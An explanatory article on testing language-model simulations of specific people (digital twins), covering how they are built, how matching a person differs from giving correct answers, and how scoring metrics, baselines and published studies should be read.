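# Testing whether AI simulations of specific people are competent or only seem so

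## What it means for a simulated person to be competent

A simulation of a person is a language model set up to answer, write or act as a particular real individual. Social scientists simulate survey respondents, hoping to try out a question or a public health message before they pay for a human sample. Other people have simulated company founders, dead relatives and themselves. A simulation built from the person's own records, such as interviews or survey answers, to predict that person's responses is usually called a digital twin.

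People who ask whether a simulation of a specific person is any good usually want to know both whether it gives the answers that person would give and whether those answers are right. A convincing voice isn't enough to settle either question.

### How a language model comes to speak as someone

A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as the conditional probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the chance of each candidate for the next token given all the tokens so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this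 a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

In pre-training, developers adjust a model's weights until it predicts well across an enormous body of human writing. This requires the model to learn far more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked multiplication correctly requires the method of multiplication, and that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Barack Obama. A pre-trained network can therefore already write in the manner of many people, real and fictional. Developers then train it further to favour helpful and accurate replies, which produces the familiar AI assistant. Having the model play a person who is confused about something conflicts with that later training.

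The model underneath a simulation, before anyone has given it anything about the person, is the simulation's base model. (Researchers also use the phrase more narrowly, for a model that has gone through pre-training and nothing else.)

The simplest way to simulate a person with a base model is to type their name and ask for answers in their voice. This can work only as far as the training text covered the person, and it hardly covers most people at all. There are three ways to give the model the person's records.

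The simplest method is to put the person's records in the prompt, the text the model receives before it produces any of its own. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes simulations of more than 1,000 Americans, each of whom had given a two-hour interview. Whenever the researchers asked a simulation a question, the software inserted that person's full transcript into the prompt, along with an instruction to imitate the person. This doesn't change the model's weights, so without the transcript only the base model remains.

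Retrieval suits archives that are too long for a prompt or mostly irrelevant to the question. Search software compares the question with passages from the person's records and adds only the closest in meaning to the prompt. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used an archive of 72,652 private messages that one volunteer had built up over about ten years, and retrieved at most five stored passages for each question. If the search misses the one message in which the volunteer addressed the question, the model gives whatever answer it would have given without the archive.

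Fine-tuning is further training on selected data. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same messages from the volunteer's conversations, so that replies like the volunteer's became more probable. They used a light form of fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. After fine-tuning, the records don't need to appear in the prompt. However, nobody can trace a given answer to a particular message, because each message's influence is spread across the add-on's weights.

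Builders often combine these methods. In every case, the underlying model has been trained on a large share of the public internet, and adding a person's records does not remove what it learned there. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the underlying system can do at least as much as all of its possible characters combined. A model simulating a person of modest abilities could also play that person's doctor, lawyer and maths teacher.

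### Manner, attitudes, knowledge and skill

A simulation may reproduce a person's manner of speech, attitudes, knowledge or skill, and it can easily reproduce one of these without the others.

Part of this division is standard in the field. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates how people say things (word choice, tone, sentence structure) from what they say (opinions, memory, reasoning). *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) comes closer to the question of competence. Kassis built a tool that compiles a public figure's work into a file for an AI agent to load, and asks what a file on the AI researcher Richard Sutton might do for a laboratory choosing its next project. The file might help the agent quote Sutton, make its answer recognisably Sutton-like, or change which project it recommends. Kassis rightly calls these "different claims", since an agent could do either of the first two and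 still recommend the same project it would have chosen without the file.

Skill is the hardest of the four to define. Knowledge is the facts and rules a person can draw on, while skill is what the person can do with them, such as noticing the one receipt in the shoebox that will cause trouble or seeing when the standard procedure does not fit. As Kassis notes, some skill is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to state it in full. A method that works from text is therefore poorly suited to capturing it. Nearly every line of someone's letters shows their manner, and many lines express an opinion. The same letters probably give a patchy picture of what the writer knows, and an even patchier one of what the writer does not know, because people seldom write about things they have never heard of. The letters mostly show the results of the writer's skill rather than the skill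 itself.

A simulation's manner and attitudes can be checked only against the person it simulates. If an accountant prefers cautious tax returns, the simulation either shows that preference or doesn't. Its knowledge and skill can also be checked for correctness, and it may match the person but be wrong, or be right where the person would be wrong.

### Matching the person and getting it right

Research on simulated students shows the disagreement clearly, because a simulated student is supposed to get things wrong. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, write that the goal of such a simulation is "not to maximize correctness". The simulation should make the mistakes that follow from the student's particular misconception on every problem where it applies, and otherwise perform at the student's level. A simulated ten-year-old who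 uses formal algebra has failed, even if the algebra is correct. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, call this capability intrusion. A broader term, competence leakage, refers to a simulation showing knowledge or reasoning that the simulated person does not have.

Other builders want a tool that doesn't reproduce its user's mistakes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personal agents, which replicate you, from personalised agents, which are tools customised for you.

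An adviser is a better example than a student, because people expect an adviser to be right. This example uses an invented British tax adviser, Ruth Calder, and a real tax rule. Employees who had to work from home could claim tax relief on £6 a week of household costs, worth £1.20 a week to someone paying tax at 20%. Those who chose to work from home could not claim, and the relief did not cover rent. According to the government's guidance page *Working from home*, the relief is not available for the tax year that began on 6 April 2026, though employees can still claim for the four previous years.

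Calder knows the old rules thoroughly, but she stopped reading the tax bulletins in 2025 and has not noticed that the relief has ended. A builder has made a simulation of her from twenty years of her letters to clients. In the autumn of 2026, a client whose employer has no office writes to the simulation.

| The client asks | The simulation answers | Calder would answer | Matches Calder? | Correct? |
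|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I claim for 2024–25? | Yes, £6 a week | Yes, £6 a week | Yes | Yes |
| Can I claim for 2026–27? | No, the relief has ended | Yes, £6 a week | No | Yes |
| Can I claim for 2026–27? | Yes, £6 a week | Yes, £6 a week | Yes | No |
| Can I claim part of my rent for 2024–25? | Yes, a share of it | No, rent does not count | No | No |

The answer about 2024–25 is both good advice and a good simulation. Telling the client that the relief has ended is good advice but a bad simulation, because the real Calder does not know it. Offering £6 a week for 2026–27 is an excellent simulation but bad advice, because the client's claim will fail. The answer about rent is bad advice and a bad simulation, since it is wrong in law and Calder would never have given it.

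Someone who checks the simulation only against tax law will credit it for saying that the relief has ended and mark it down for repeating Calder's error, while someone who checks it only against Calder will do the reverse. Neither can rely on the style of the replies, since all four could open with a remark about the weather and close with Calder's usual sign-off. The client wrote in because she does not know the rules, so she would find the advice about rent as convincing as the rest.

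One way to get a capable model to reproduce Calder's mistakes is to ask it to predict in the third person what she will do, rather than to act as her. *HACHIMI-II*, a 2026 paper on simulated students, recasts the task this way because, it argues, a model acting as a learner has to suppress its knowledge, whereas a model predicting what the learner will do next can use it. In Calder's case, a model that has the 2026 rule could use it to work out exactly where a woman who stopped reading in 2025 will go wrong.

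### Why the base model has to be in the comparison

Checking an answer against both Calder and the law doesn't show where the answer came from. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* that when one model simulates a thousand survey respondents, it has the same stored facts available for all of them, and nothing guarantees that it won't use those facts when simulating a respondent who shouldn't know them. The same is true of simulated advisers. So a tester also needs to ask the base model the client's questions without giving it any information about Calder, a condition known as an empty persona.

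The base model may well also answer that the client can claim £6 a week for 2024–25, since the figure is on a public government page. If it does, the simulation's correct answer is just as useful to the client, but it is no evidence that the simulation got anything from Calder's letters, let alone that it captured her expertise.

Mistakes need the same check, which is easier to overlook. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose weights were frozen before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which therefore names France as the champions. A base model whose training text ended before the tax change would likewise give £6 a week for 2026–27, with or without Calder's letters. Its error would match hers because she stopped reading at about the time its training text ended. A tester who compared the simulation only with Calder would count the match as a striking success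 in reproducing her individual blind spot.

Leaving out either of the other two comparisons causes a different problem. Suppose the base model wrongly allows the rent and the simulation correctly refuses it. The letters evidently changed the answer, but any tax adviser's letters might have done the same, and without Calder's own answer we can't tell whether the simulation is like her. Now suppose Calder and the simulation both offer £6 for 2026–27, while an up-to-date base model refuses. This is good evidence that the simulation has picked up something particular to Calder, but we need to check the law to know that it is a mistake.

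Comparing a simulation's answer with the person's, the base model's and the correct one is informative only when those three do not all agree. Suppose a client who works at home by choice asks about the relief for 2026–27. Calder would refuse the claim because choosing to work at home never qualified, and the base model would refuse it because the relief has ended. Refusal is also correct in law, so a refusal from the simulation would not show where its answer came from. If the client's employer had no office, Calder would allow the claim, while the base model would still correctly refuse it.

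### What depends on the difference

A researcher usually needs a simulation to match what people actually know, including what they get wrong. Stanford HAI describes simulations as a way to ask "what if" questions about how people would respond to a policy or a product. If a researcher asks how many employees will keep claiming a relief that no longer exists, a simulated public that knows the 2026 rule perfectly will produce the answer "none", which reflects the model's knowledge rather than the employees' behavior.

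People seeking advice need it to be true but are badly placed to check it. In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined online discussion of unofficial simulations of Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese education adviser who died in March 2026. They note that users may turn to such a simulation because they lack the knowledge to judge its advice. One commenter drew the necessary distinction between Zhang's familiar tone and the sources of information and analytical judgment behind it. Shi and DiFranzo write that a simulation keeps the expert's reputation but not the expert's ability to revise the advice. The same is true of commercial copies of living experts, unless the experts keep checking what the copies tell people.

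Delegation is awkward because the person delegating wants some of each. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine a virtual chief of staff that answers your email as you would. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent ordering a meal for a vegan, where a smooth checkout isn't enough if there is meat in the basket. If Calder handed her inbox to her simulation, she would want it to keep her caution and her way with nervous clients, but presumably not her ignorance of the 2026 rule. The simulation would then be sending advice in her name that she has never given and would contradict if the client phoned her.

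## How a simulation's answers are scored against the real person's

Scoring starts with held-out questions, which the person has answered without the simulation being given the answers. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected people's answers on 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to apply for a particular job, and matched each answer with the one from that person's digital twin. Researchers have several formulas for comparing the two sets of answers, and a simulation can do very well on one formula and fail another.

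### How far apart the answers are

The usual starting point is individual-level accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range of the scale)

The mean absolute deviation is the average absolute difference between each simulation's answer and its own person's answer. The score is 1 minus this deviation divided by the scale's range. A seven-point scale runs from 1 to 7, so its range is 6, and a simulation that answers 6 where its person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) applies the same formula to five-point ratings of advertisements, where the range is 4.

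Answers that have no order, such as a choice of religion, can't be scored by distance. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built digital twins from a long-running German household survey and scored these answers 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an all-or-nothing rule for all 177 of its questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behaviour. This rule is much harsher than the distance formula when answers are ordered. If a simulation picks "agree" for someone who picked "strongly agree" on a five-point scale, it scores 0 under the all-or-nothing rule but 0.75 under the distance formula. An accuracy of 70% is therefore a far better result under the all-or-nothing rule.

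A more serious weakness of accuracy is that it can be the same whether or not the simulations distinguish between people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. If the simulations predict 3 for both, they don't distinguish the two people at all. If they predict 3 for the person who answered 2 and 5 for the person who answered 4, they put the two in the right order. In both cases, each prediction is off by one point and accuracy is 0.833.

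The formula tends to favour safe answers. If a simulator has to give everyone the same answer, the median minimises the mean absolute deviation, and it will score very well on a question where most people sit near the middle of the scale. Something similar happened in a later version of the study by Park and colleagues. In five economic games, a model fine-tuned on participants' own answers gave nearly everyone the same answer, yet it came closer to their choices than any of the simulations that worked from a prompt.

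### Whether the simulations tell people apart

To find out whether the simulations distinguish one person from another, researchers take a single question and calculate the correlation across people. If hᵢ is person i's answer, sᵢ is the answer from that person's simulation, and h̄ and s̄ are the averages over everyone, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

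The correlation, r, is close to 1 when people who answer above average have simulations that also answer above average, 0 when there is no such relationship, and negative when their simulations tend to answer below average. If every simulation gives the same answer, the formula divides by zero, and Peng et al. and Kinzinger and Hartmann both record the correlation as 0. To average over many questions, they convert each correlation to Fisher's z, ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], which has a roughly normal distribution, and then convert the average back to a correlation.

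Accuracy may barely rise even when correlation rises a lot. In the study by Peng and colleagues, one outcome measured how much people felt they lacked control. For that outcome, simulations given only demographic facts reached an accuracy of 0.892 and a correlation of 0.105. With each person's full survey record, accuracy rose to 0.907 and correlation to 0.555.

Adding two points to every simulated answer doesn't change the correlation with the real answers, so simulations can rank people perfectly and still get every person's answer wrong. That may not matter to a company deciding which customers to approach first, but it does matter to someone who has asked a simulation to fill in a form for them.

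A third measure compares the spread of the two columns:

ratio of standard deviations = standard deviation of the simulations' answers ÷ standard deviation of the people's answers

A ratio below 1 means that the simulations' answers vary less than the people's. Peng and colleagues found this for 154 of their 164 outcomes. Kinzinger and Hartmann report both the average ratio and the share of questions on which it falls below 1. Reporting both is sensible because an average near 1 could come from some questions with far too little spread and others with far too much.

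The measures give conflicting results even with only two people. The table extends the example. All its predictions are for people who answered 2 and 4, in that order.

| Predictions | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.833 | 0 by convention | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.833 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.667 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.667 | −1 | 1 |

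If two people answered 2 and 4, predicting 4 and 2 gives exactly the right spread but gets both people backwards. With only two people, the correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined, but real studies use hundreds. If someone shuffled a thousand good simulations and matched each to the wrong person, the ratio of the two spreads would not change, while the correlation would fall to about zero.

### Why two correlations with the same name are not comparable

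Park and colleagues also report correlations, and theirs look much higher, at 0.78 for personality traits and 0.66 for economic games, compared with an average of 0.197 in the study by Peng and colleagues. But Park and colleagues calculated the correlation across questions for each person and then averaged over people, so i in the formula now runs over one person's answers to different questions. Peng and colleagues point out that they calculated theirs across people, for one outcome at a time.

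Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, rate how much they enjoy three things on a seven-point scale. A model with no information about either of them gives the same generic ratings for both.

| | A day off | A work meeting | A traffic jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Generic ratings, used for both | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Across the three questions, the generic ratings correlate perfectly with both Ann's answers and Ben's. Achieving this requires only knowing that people prefer days off to traffic jams. The ratings miss the obvious difference between the two people, which is that Ann enjoys everything more, so the correlation across people is 0 on all three questions.

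The correlation across people can also be high when the correlation across questions is low. Suppose Ann's simulation answered 3, 5 and 7, and Ben's answered 1, 3 and 5. Ann's simulation would correctly give a higher answer than Ben's on every question, so the correlation across people would be 1. But for each person, the correlation across questions would be −1, because both simulations would rate traffic jams highest.

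The correlation across questions is useful for predicting which of ten slogans a particular customer would like most, while the correlation across people is useful for predicting which customers would like a particular slogan. A study can do well on one and badly on the other, and converting between them requires the underlying answers. Comparing 0.78 with 0.197 therefore doesn't show that the interview-based simulations were four times as good.

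The correlation across questions is also unreliable when there are few questions. For the economic games, Park and colleagues calculated each participant's correlation from five games, then divided it by the correlation between the participant's original and later choices. The result averaged 0.66, with a standard deviation of 2.83. The spread is probably due to the division, since the divisor would be close to zero for a participant whose two sets of choices barely correlated.

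Two correlations may differ even when both are computed across people. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* uses Kendall's tau-b, which compares every pair of participants. It is based on the number of pairs that the simulations put in the right order minus the number they reverse, with an adjustment for ties. Tau is usually lower than a Pearson correlation on the same data. For two normally distributed variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.33.

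### Allowing for people's own inconsistency

People don't always agree with themselves. When Park and colleagues gave participants the same questions again two weeks later, participants repeated 81.25% of their General Social Survey answers. It seems unfair to expect a simulation to do better than that, so many studies report a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ person's test-retest consistency

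The interview-based simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. A score of 1 means that a simulation predicts a person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them when asked again.

A simulation can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so test-retest consistency isn't quite the ceiling that researchers sometimes take it to be. Someone who picks tea over coffee at random 70% of the time will give the same answer twice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A simulation that always picks tea will be right 70% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.2 (0.70 / 0.58).

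A larger problem is that dividing by consistency doesn't correct for the accuracy a simulation could get by guessing. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans and repeated 17 of the tasks about two weeks later. Scored by distance and averaged over the tasks, the participants were 81.72% consistent and their digital twins were 71.72% accurate, for a normalised accuracy of about 0.88. That is slightly higher than the 0.85 for the interview-based simulations, but random guessing also scored much higher on these tasks than on the General Social Survey. It was 59.17% accurate on these tasks, or 0.72 after normalising, compared with 27.03%, or 0.33, on the General Social Survey, where near misses got no credit.

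The interview-based simulations scored lower than the twins that Toubia and colleagues tested when measured from zero (0.85 against 0.88), but higher when measured from chance. They covered 77% of the distance from chance to human consistency, and the twins covered 56%. The 0.85 and 0.88 therefore shouldn't be compared directly. The percentages don't show that interviews are the better method either, because the questions were different.

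### What a score has to beat

Random guessing does so well under the distance formula because most wrong answers miss by only a few points. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly across a seven-point scale. Random answers will then score 0.619 on average, and a simulation that says 4 every time will score 0.714. If everyone answers between 3 and 5, saying 4 every time scores at least 0.833. An accuracy figure therefore means little until the tester has run some simpler conditions on the same questions for comparison.

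Peng and colleagues ran three relevant baselines. Random answers, drawn evenly from the scale without a language model, measure the accuracy that the formula assigns to chance. An empty persona, with no information about the individual, measures the accuracy of the base model by itself. A demographics-only persona measures the accuracy possible from a rough description of the person, in this case 14 facts including age, income and political party. The rest of the person's records add value only if they raise accuracy further. The table gives each condition's accuracy, and that accuracy divided by the participants' test-retest consistency of 0.817, the figure from Toubia and colleagues.

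| Condition | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ 0.817 |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.77 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.90 |
| Demographics-only persona | 0.746 | 0.91 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.92 |
| The people themselves, about two weeks later | 0.817 | 1.00 |

These twins are 92% as accurate as the people themselves, but a model given no information about the person scores 90% on the same measure, and random numbers score 77%. A company selling the twins could truthfully advertise the 92% figure, and most buyers would overestimate how much the twins had captured about each person.

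A more informative measure is the share of the possible improvement that the twin achieves. The empty persona scores 0.734, which is 0.083 below human consistency (0.817). The full twin, given some 128,000 characters of survey questions and the person's answers, scores 0.748. This improvement of 0.014 closes about 17% of the gap. The 14 demographic facts alone close about 14% of it. The remaining difference of 0.002 between the demographics-only persona and the full twin is small enough to be chance.

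The records still helped the model sort people somewhat better, even though accuracy barely improved. On the same outcomes, the average correlation across people rose from 0.080 for the empty persona to 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full record. The empty persona probably had some correlation because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the wording.

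The 17% and the 92% are rough figures because both rely on the 0.817, which comes from the same panel of participants but from different tasks, the 17 that Toubia and colleagues repeated. Nobody knows how consistently people would have answered the new questions. If their consistency on those were 0.78, the twin would close about 30% of the gap, and if it were 0.85, about 12%. The improvement of 0.014 over the empty persona doesn't depend on the retest, so it is the safest number to quote.

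That improvement can be much larger elsewhere. In one of the set-ups that Kinzinger and Hartmann tested on the German survey, the full twins had an accuracy of 0.762, close to 0.748, but the empty persona scored only 0.65 to 0.66. The personal records therefore added almost 11 percentage points instead of 1.4, a difference that the full twins' accuracy alone would not show. Kinzinger and Hartmann argue for this reason that every paper on digital twins should include an empty persona. There seems to be little excuse for leaving it out, since it only requires running the model again with less text.

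The choice of questions also affects the score. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted their held-out questions by how well the empty persona had done on them. On the easiest third, the twins scored between 88% and 91% whether they had only basic demographics or the full record, because the person had usually given the most common answer. A tester could raise a simulation's overall accuracy just by asking more questions like these.

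## How well simulations predict a person's attitudes and choices

The two best-known research projects on digital twins appear to contradict each other. Park and colleagues found that a language model predicted people's survey answers far better from a two-hour interview than from a few demographic facts. Peng and colleagues gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and found almost no improvement in accuracy over demographics. Both findings look sound. They most likely differ because Park and colleagues tested their simulations on matters close to what participants had already told them, while Peng and colleagues mostly asked about new topics.

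### What a two-hour interview adds

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults in the summer of 2024 and paid each of them $60 for the interview and a first round of tests. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The interviewer took its main questions from the existing American Voices Project script and made up follow-up questions during the conversation. The script covers people's life stories and their views on current issues, and was not written with the later tests in mind.

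Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers simulated each person in several ways. One simulation used the interview transcript, another used the person's survey answers (excluding the answer to be predicted), and another used both. For comparison, they also ran a persona based only on demographics.

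The often-quoted result that such simulations are 85% as accurate as the people themselves comes from the 2024 version of the paper. Park and colleagues have since revised it under the title *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, and again in November 2026 as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports*, and the figures changed each time. The table gives accuracy on the General Social Survey, with the normalised score in brackets.

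| | 2024 version | First revision | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Questions scored | 177 | 150 | 150 |
| Demographics-only persona | | (0.74) | 60.4% (0.76) |
| Interview | 68.85% (0.85) | 65.67% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.87) |
| Interview and survey answers | | (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |
| The people themselves, two weeks later | 81.25% | 79.53% | 79.5% |

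For the first revision, the researchers compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 that the interviewer had more or less asked already. Accuracy fell by about three points, so those questions probably raised the original 85%, but not by much, since people were also less consistent on the questions that remained.

The current version includes a comparison with a rule that gives everyone the most common answer to each question. The rule scores 59.3% and the demographics-only persona scores 60.4%, so knowing someone's age, race, gender and politics adds about one percentage point. The interview and survey answers together raise accuracy to 72.8%, which closes about 65% of the gap between the demographics-only persona and people's own consistency. This is good evidence that a model can learn something about a particular person from that person's records.

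Some of the improvement comes from the model looking up answers in the interview. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain a direct answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If the demographics-only persona would have got 60% of the directly stated answers right anyway, looking them up can explain at most four of the nine points that the interview adds. The rest has to come from inference. For example, the model can infer that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, even though the interviewer never asked. The General Social Survey covers such facts about people's lives as well as their attitudes. Interviews helped most with questions about background, work, religion and class, while survey answers were the better guide to attitudes.

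Predictions of personality scores improved too. On a scale from 1 to 5, the demographics-only persona missed people's scores by 0.65 on average, the same error as predicting the sample average for everyone. With the interview and survey answers, the error fell to 0.47. People who retook the test differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30.

When predicting choices in five economic games, however, the simulations were only about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone. In one of these, the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much of it to share. With choices in all five games put on a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average gives an error of 0.28. The demographics-only persona had an error of 0.27, the interview simulation 0.28 and the simulation with both sources 0.29. People repeated their own choices with an error of 0.21, so individual choices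 were partly predictable, but the two-hour interviews didn't help the model predict them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on those values when money is at stake. The simulations also chose the selfishly rational option too often.

Outsiders can't rerun the main experiment because the interviews are private, although academics can apply for the survey responses. Three of the researchers are founders of Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data before founding the company and revised the paper afterwards. Their connection to the company is a reason to want an independent test on public data.

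### The same people, asked something new

Toubia and colleagues provided the public data. They surveyed a panel of Americans in four rounds in early 2025, starting with 2,509 people and ending with 2,058, who spent an average of 2.4 hours on the questions. The data cover personality, reasoning ability, financial preferences and demographics. The researchers set aside for testing 16 classic experiments on human judgment and a study of which products people would buy at various prices.

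The method used to build the twins made little difference to accuracy, which ranged from 67.9% to 71.9% across about a dozen methods. Pasting in a person's answers as plain text scored 71.7%, asking the model to reason first scored 70.4%, and fine-tuning scored 69.6%.

The twins were also very wrong on some questions, despite their respectable average accuracy. Given a choice between a vaccine with a 5% chance of death and a flu with a 10% chance of death, about 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. When choosing between two lotteries, people were split, but every twin took the safer one. About 45% of the people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

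Toubia and colleagues didn't test a demographics-only persona, so they couldn't tell how much the 500 answers had contributed. Peng and colleagues went back to the same panel to find out. The team of 23 researchers ran 19 new studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 panel members took part in at least one. They preregistered the studies, filing their plans and 164 outcomes before collecting the data. The topics included hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods, political donations and the sharing of misinformation. *Science Advances* published the results in 2026 as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*.

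Peng and colleagues compare the full twins' average correlation of 0.197 (against 0.145 with demographics alone) to the correlation between height and intelligence. Another way to get a feel for it is to pick two people at random and ask which of them will give the higher answer. If answers and predictions are roughly normally distributed, a simulation with correlation r gets this right with probability

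½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

For the full twins this is 56%, and for the demographics-only personas it is 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The improvement over chance is real, since the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but it is too small to rely on for a decision such as choosing a business partner.

Records may have helped much more in Park and colleagues' project than in Peng and colleagues' because they were more closely related to the questions being predicted. Park and colleagues gave their survey simulations a person's other answers to the same survey, and their interviews covered much of the same ground. Peng and colleagues' twins had to use personality scales and reasoning tests to predict whether someone would share a particular news article. Among the new outcomes in that study, correlations tended to be higher for those related to personality, which the records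 cover at length. Kinzinger and Hartmann, whose held-out questions came from the same German survey as their records, also found that records helped a lot.

Other panels fit this explanation reasonably well. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch respondents' answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. The simulations came closer to the overall distribution of answers, especially on stable attributes and values, but still predicted individuals poorly. Park and colleagues themselves point out that an interview about fashion isn't worth paying for if the task is to predict how someone exercises.

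### How the twins go wrong

The twins are too similar to one another. Peng and colleagues explain this by treating the base model's answer as a starting guess that a person's records should shift, but the records don't shift it very far. On average, a twin's answer differed from the empty persona's by 17.5% of the scale and from its own person's by 25.2%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that when models predicted personality scores from people's own writing, many configurations stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone, even when their average error was low.

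The low variation in simulated answers, which Peng and colleagues count as a distortion, is partly what a good forecaster should produce. If you know little about someone, your best guess is close to the average. Predictions that correlate with people's answers at r have the smallest squared error when their standard deviation is r times that of the answers. At a correlation of 0.2, the best individual predictions would therefore vary only a fifth as much as the real answers. A simulated electorate with that little variety would be useless, so builders have to choose between the best guess for each person and a realistic spread of answers across the group, at least until the correlation is much higher.

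Simulations given more information about a person matched that person more closely, and their answers varied more, as people's do. In the current version of the study by Park and colleagues, simulations given only demographics produced answers with 70% of the spread of people's answers, compared with 87% for simulations that also had interview and survey answers. The demographics-only simulations agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers added, they agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

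Stereotyping is harder to excuse than caution. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only personas (13.2% of the scale away) than to those of the people, which could by itself reflect sensible caution. But a cautious forecaster would understate the differences between groups, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center's synthetic respondents exaggerated them and made some opinions look almost universal. Park and colleagues measured how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 among the participants and 0.57 among their demographics-only simulations. When told that someone was conservative, the model gave them conservative views on nearly everything. Giving the model interview and survey answers reduced the correlation to 0.38, still well above the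 participants' own.

Twins are also less accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that Pew's synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The training text may represent some groups better than others. Moderates may also give more answers near the middle of the scale, where the distance formula gives cautious guesses good scores. And some groups repeat their own answers less reliably, which makes them harder to predict.

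Park and colleagues checked the second possibility. The accuracy of the demographics-only personas differed by 7.9 percentage points between the ideological groups that were easiest and hardest to predict. With both sources, this gap fell to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in the participants' own consistency. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. But richer records don't narrow every gap, since the one by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

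The twins' opinions are also biased in particular directions. Peng and colleagues found that, compared with the people they simulated, the twins gave answers showing more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less concern about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. The twins also gave ideas lower creativity ratings for coming from humans. A shared bias does more damage than random errors because it doesn't cancel out over a thousand twins. A company that tested its hiring algorithm on these twins would overestimate how readily people would accept it, however many twins it asked.

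How far the twins lean toward a party seems to depend on the model and the topic. On 92 survey questions related to ideology, Park and colleagues found practically no partisan lean in Claude Opus 5.5, with or without the personal records. Experts aren't good at predicting where the twins' errors will be. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for humans and for twins. The true effect fell within the margin of error of the group's predictions in all five experiments for the humans, but in only two for the twins.

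### Newer models and longer records

Peng and colleagues found that plain GPT-4.1 did at least as well overall as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data, and Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour. GPT-4.1's best results came with the temperature at zero, a setting that makes the model pick the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The correlation was then 0.232 and accuracy 0.752.

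GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the newest models, and results from Park and colleagues suggest that predictions are still improving. On the same 150 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.4% when given the interview, compared with 65.7% for GPT-4o. With only demographics, the score rose much less, from about 59% to 60.4%. The newer model therefore seems better at using what a person has said, although other changes to the set-up may explain some of the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 still couldn't predict people's choices in the economic games.

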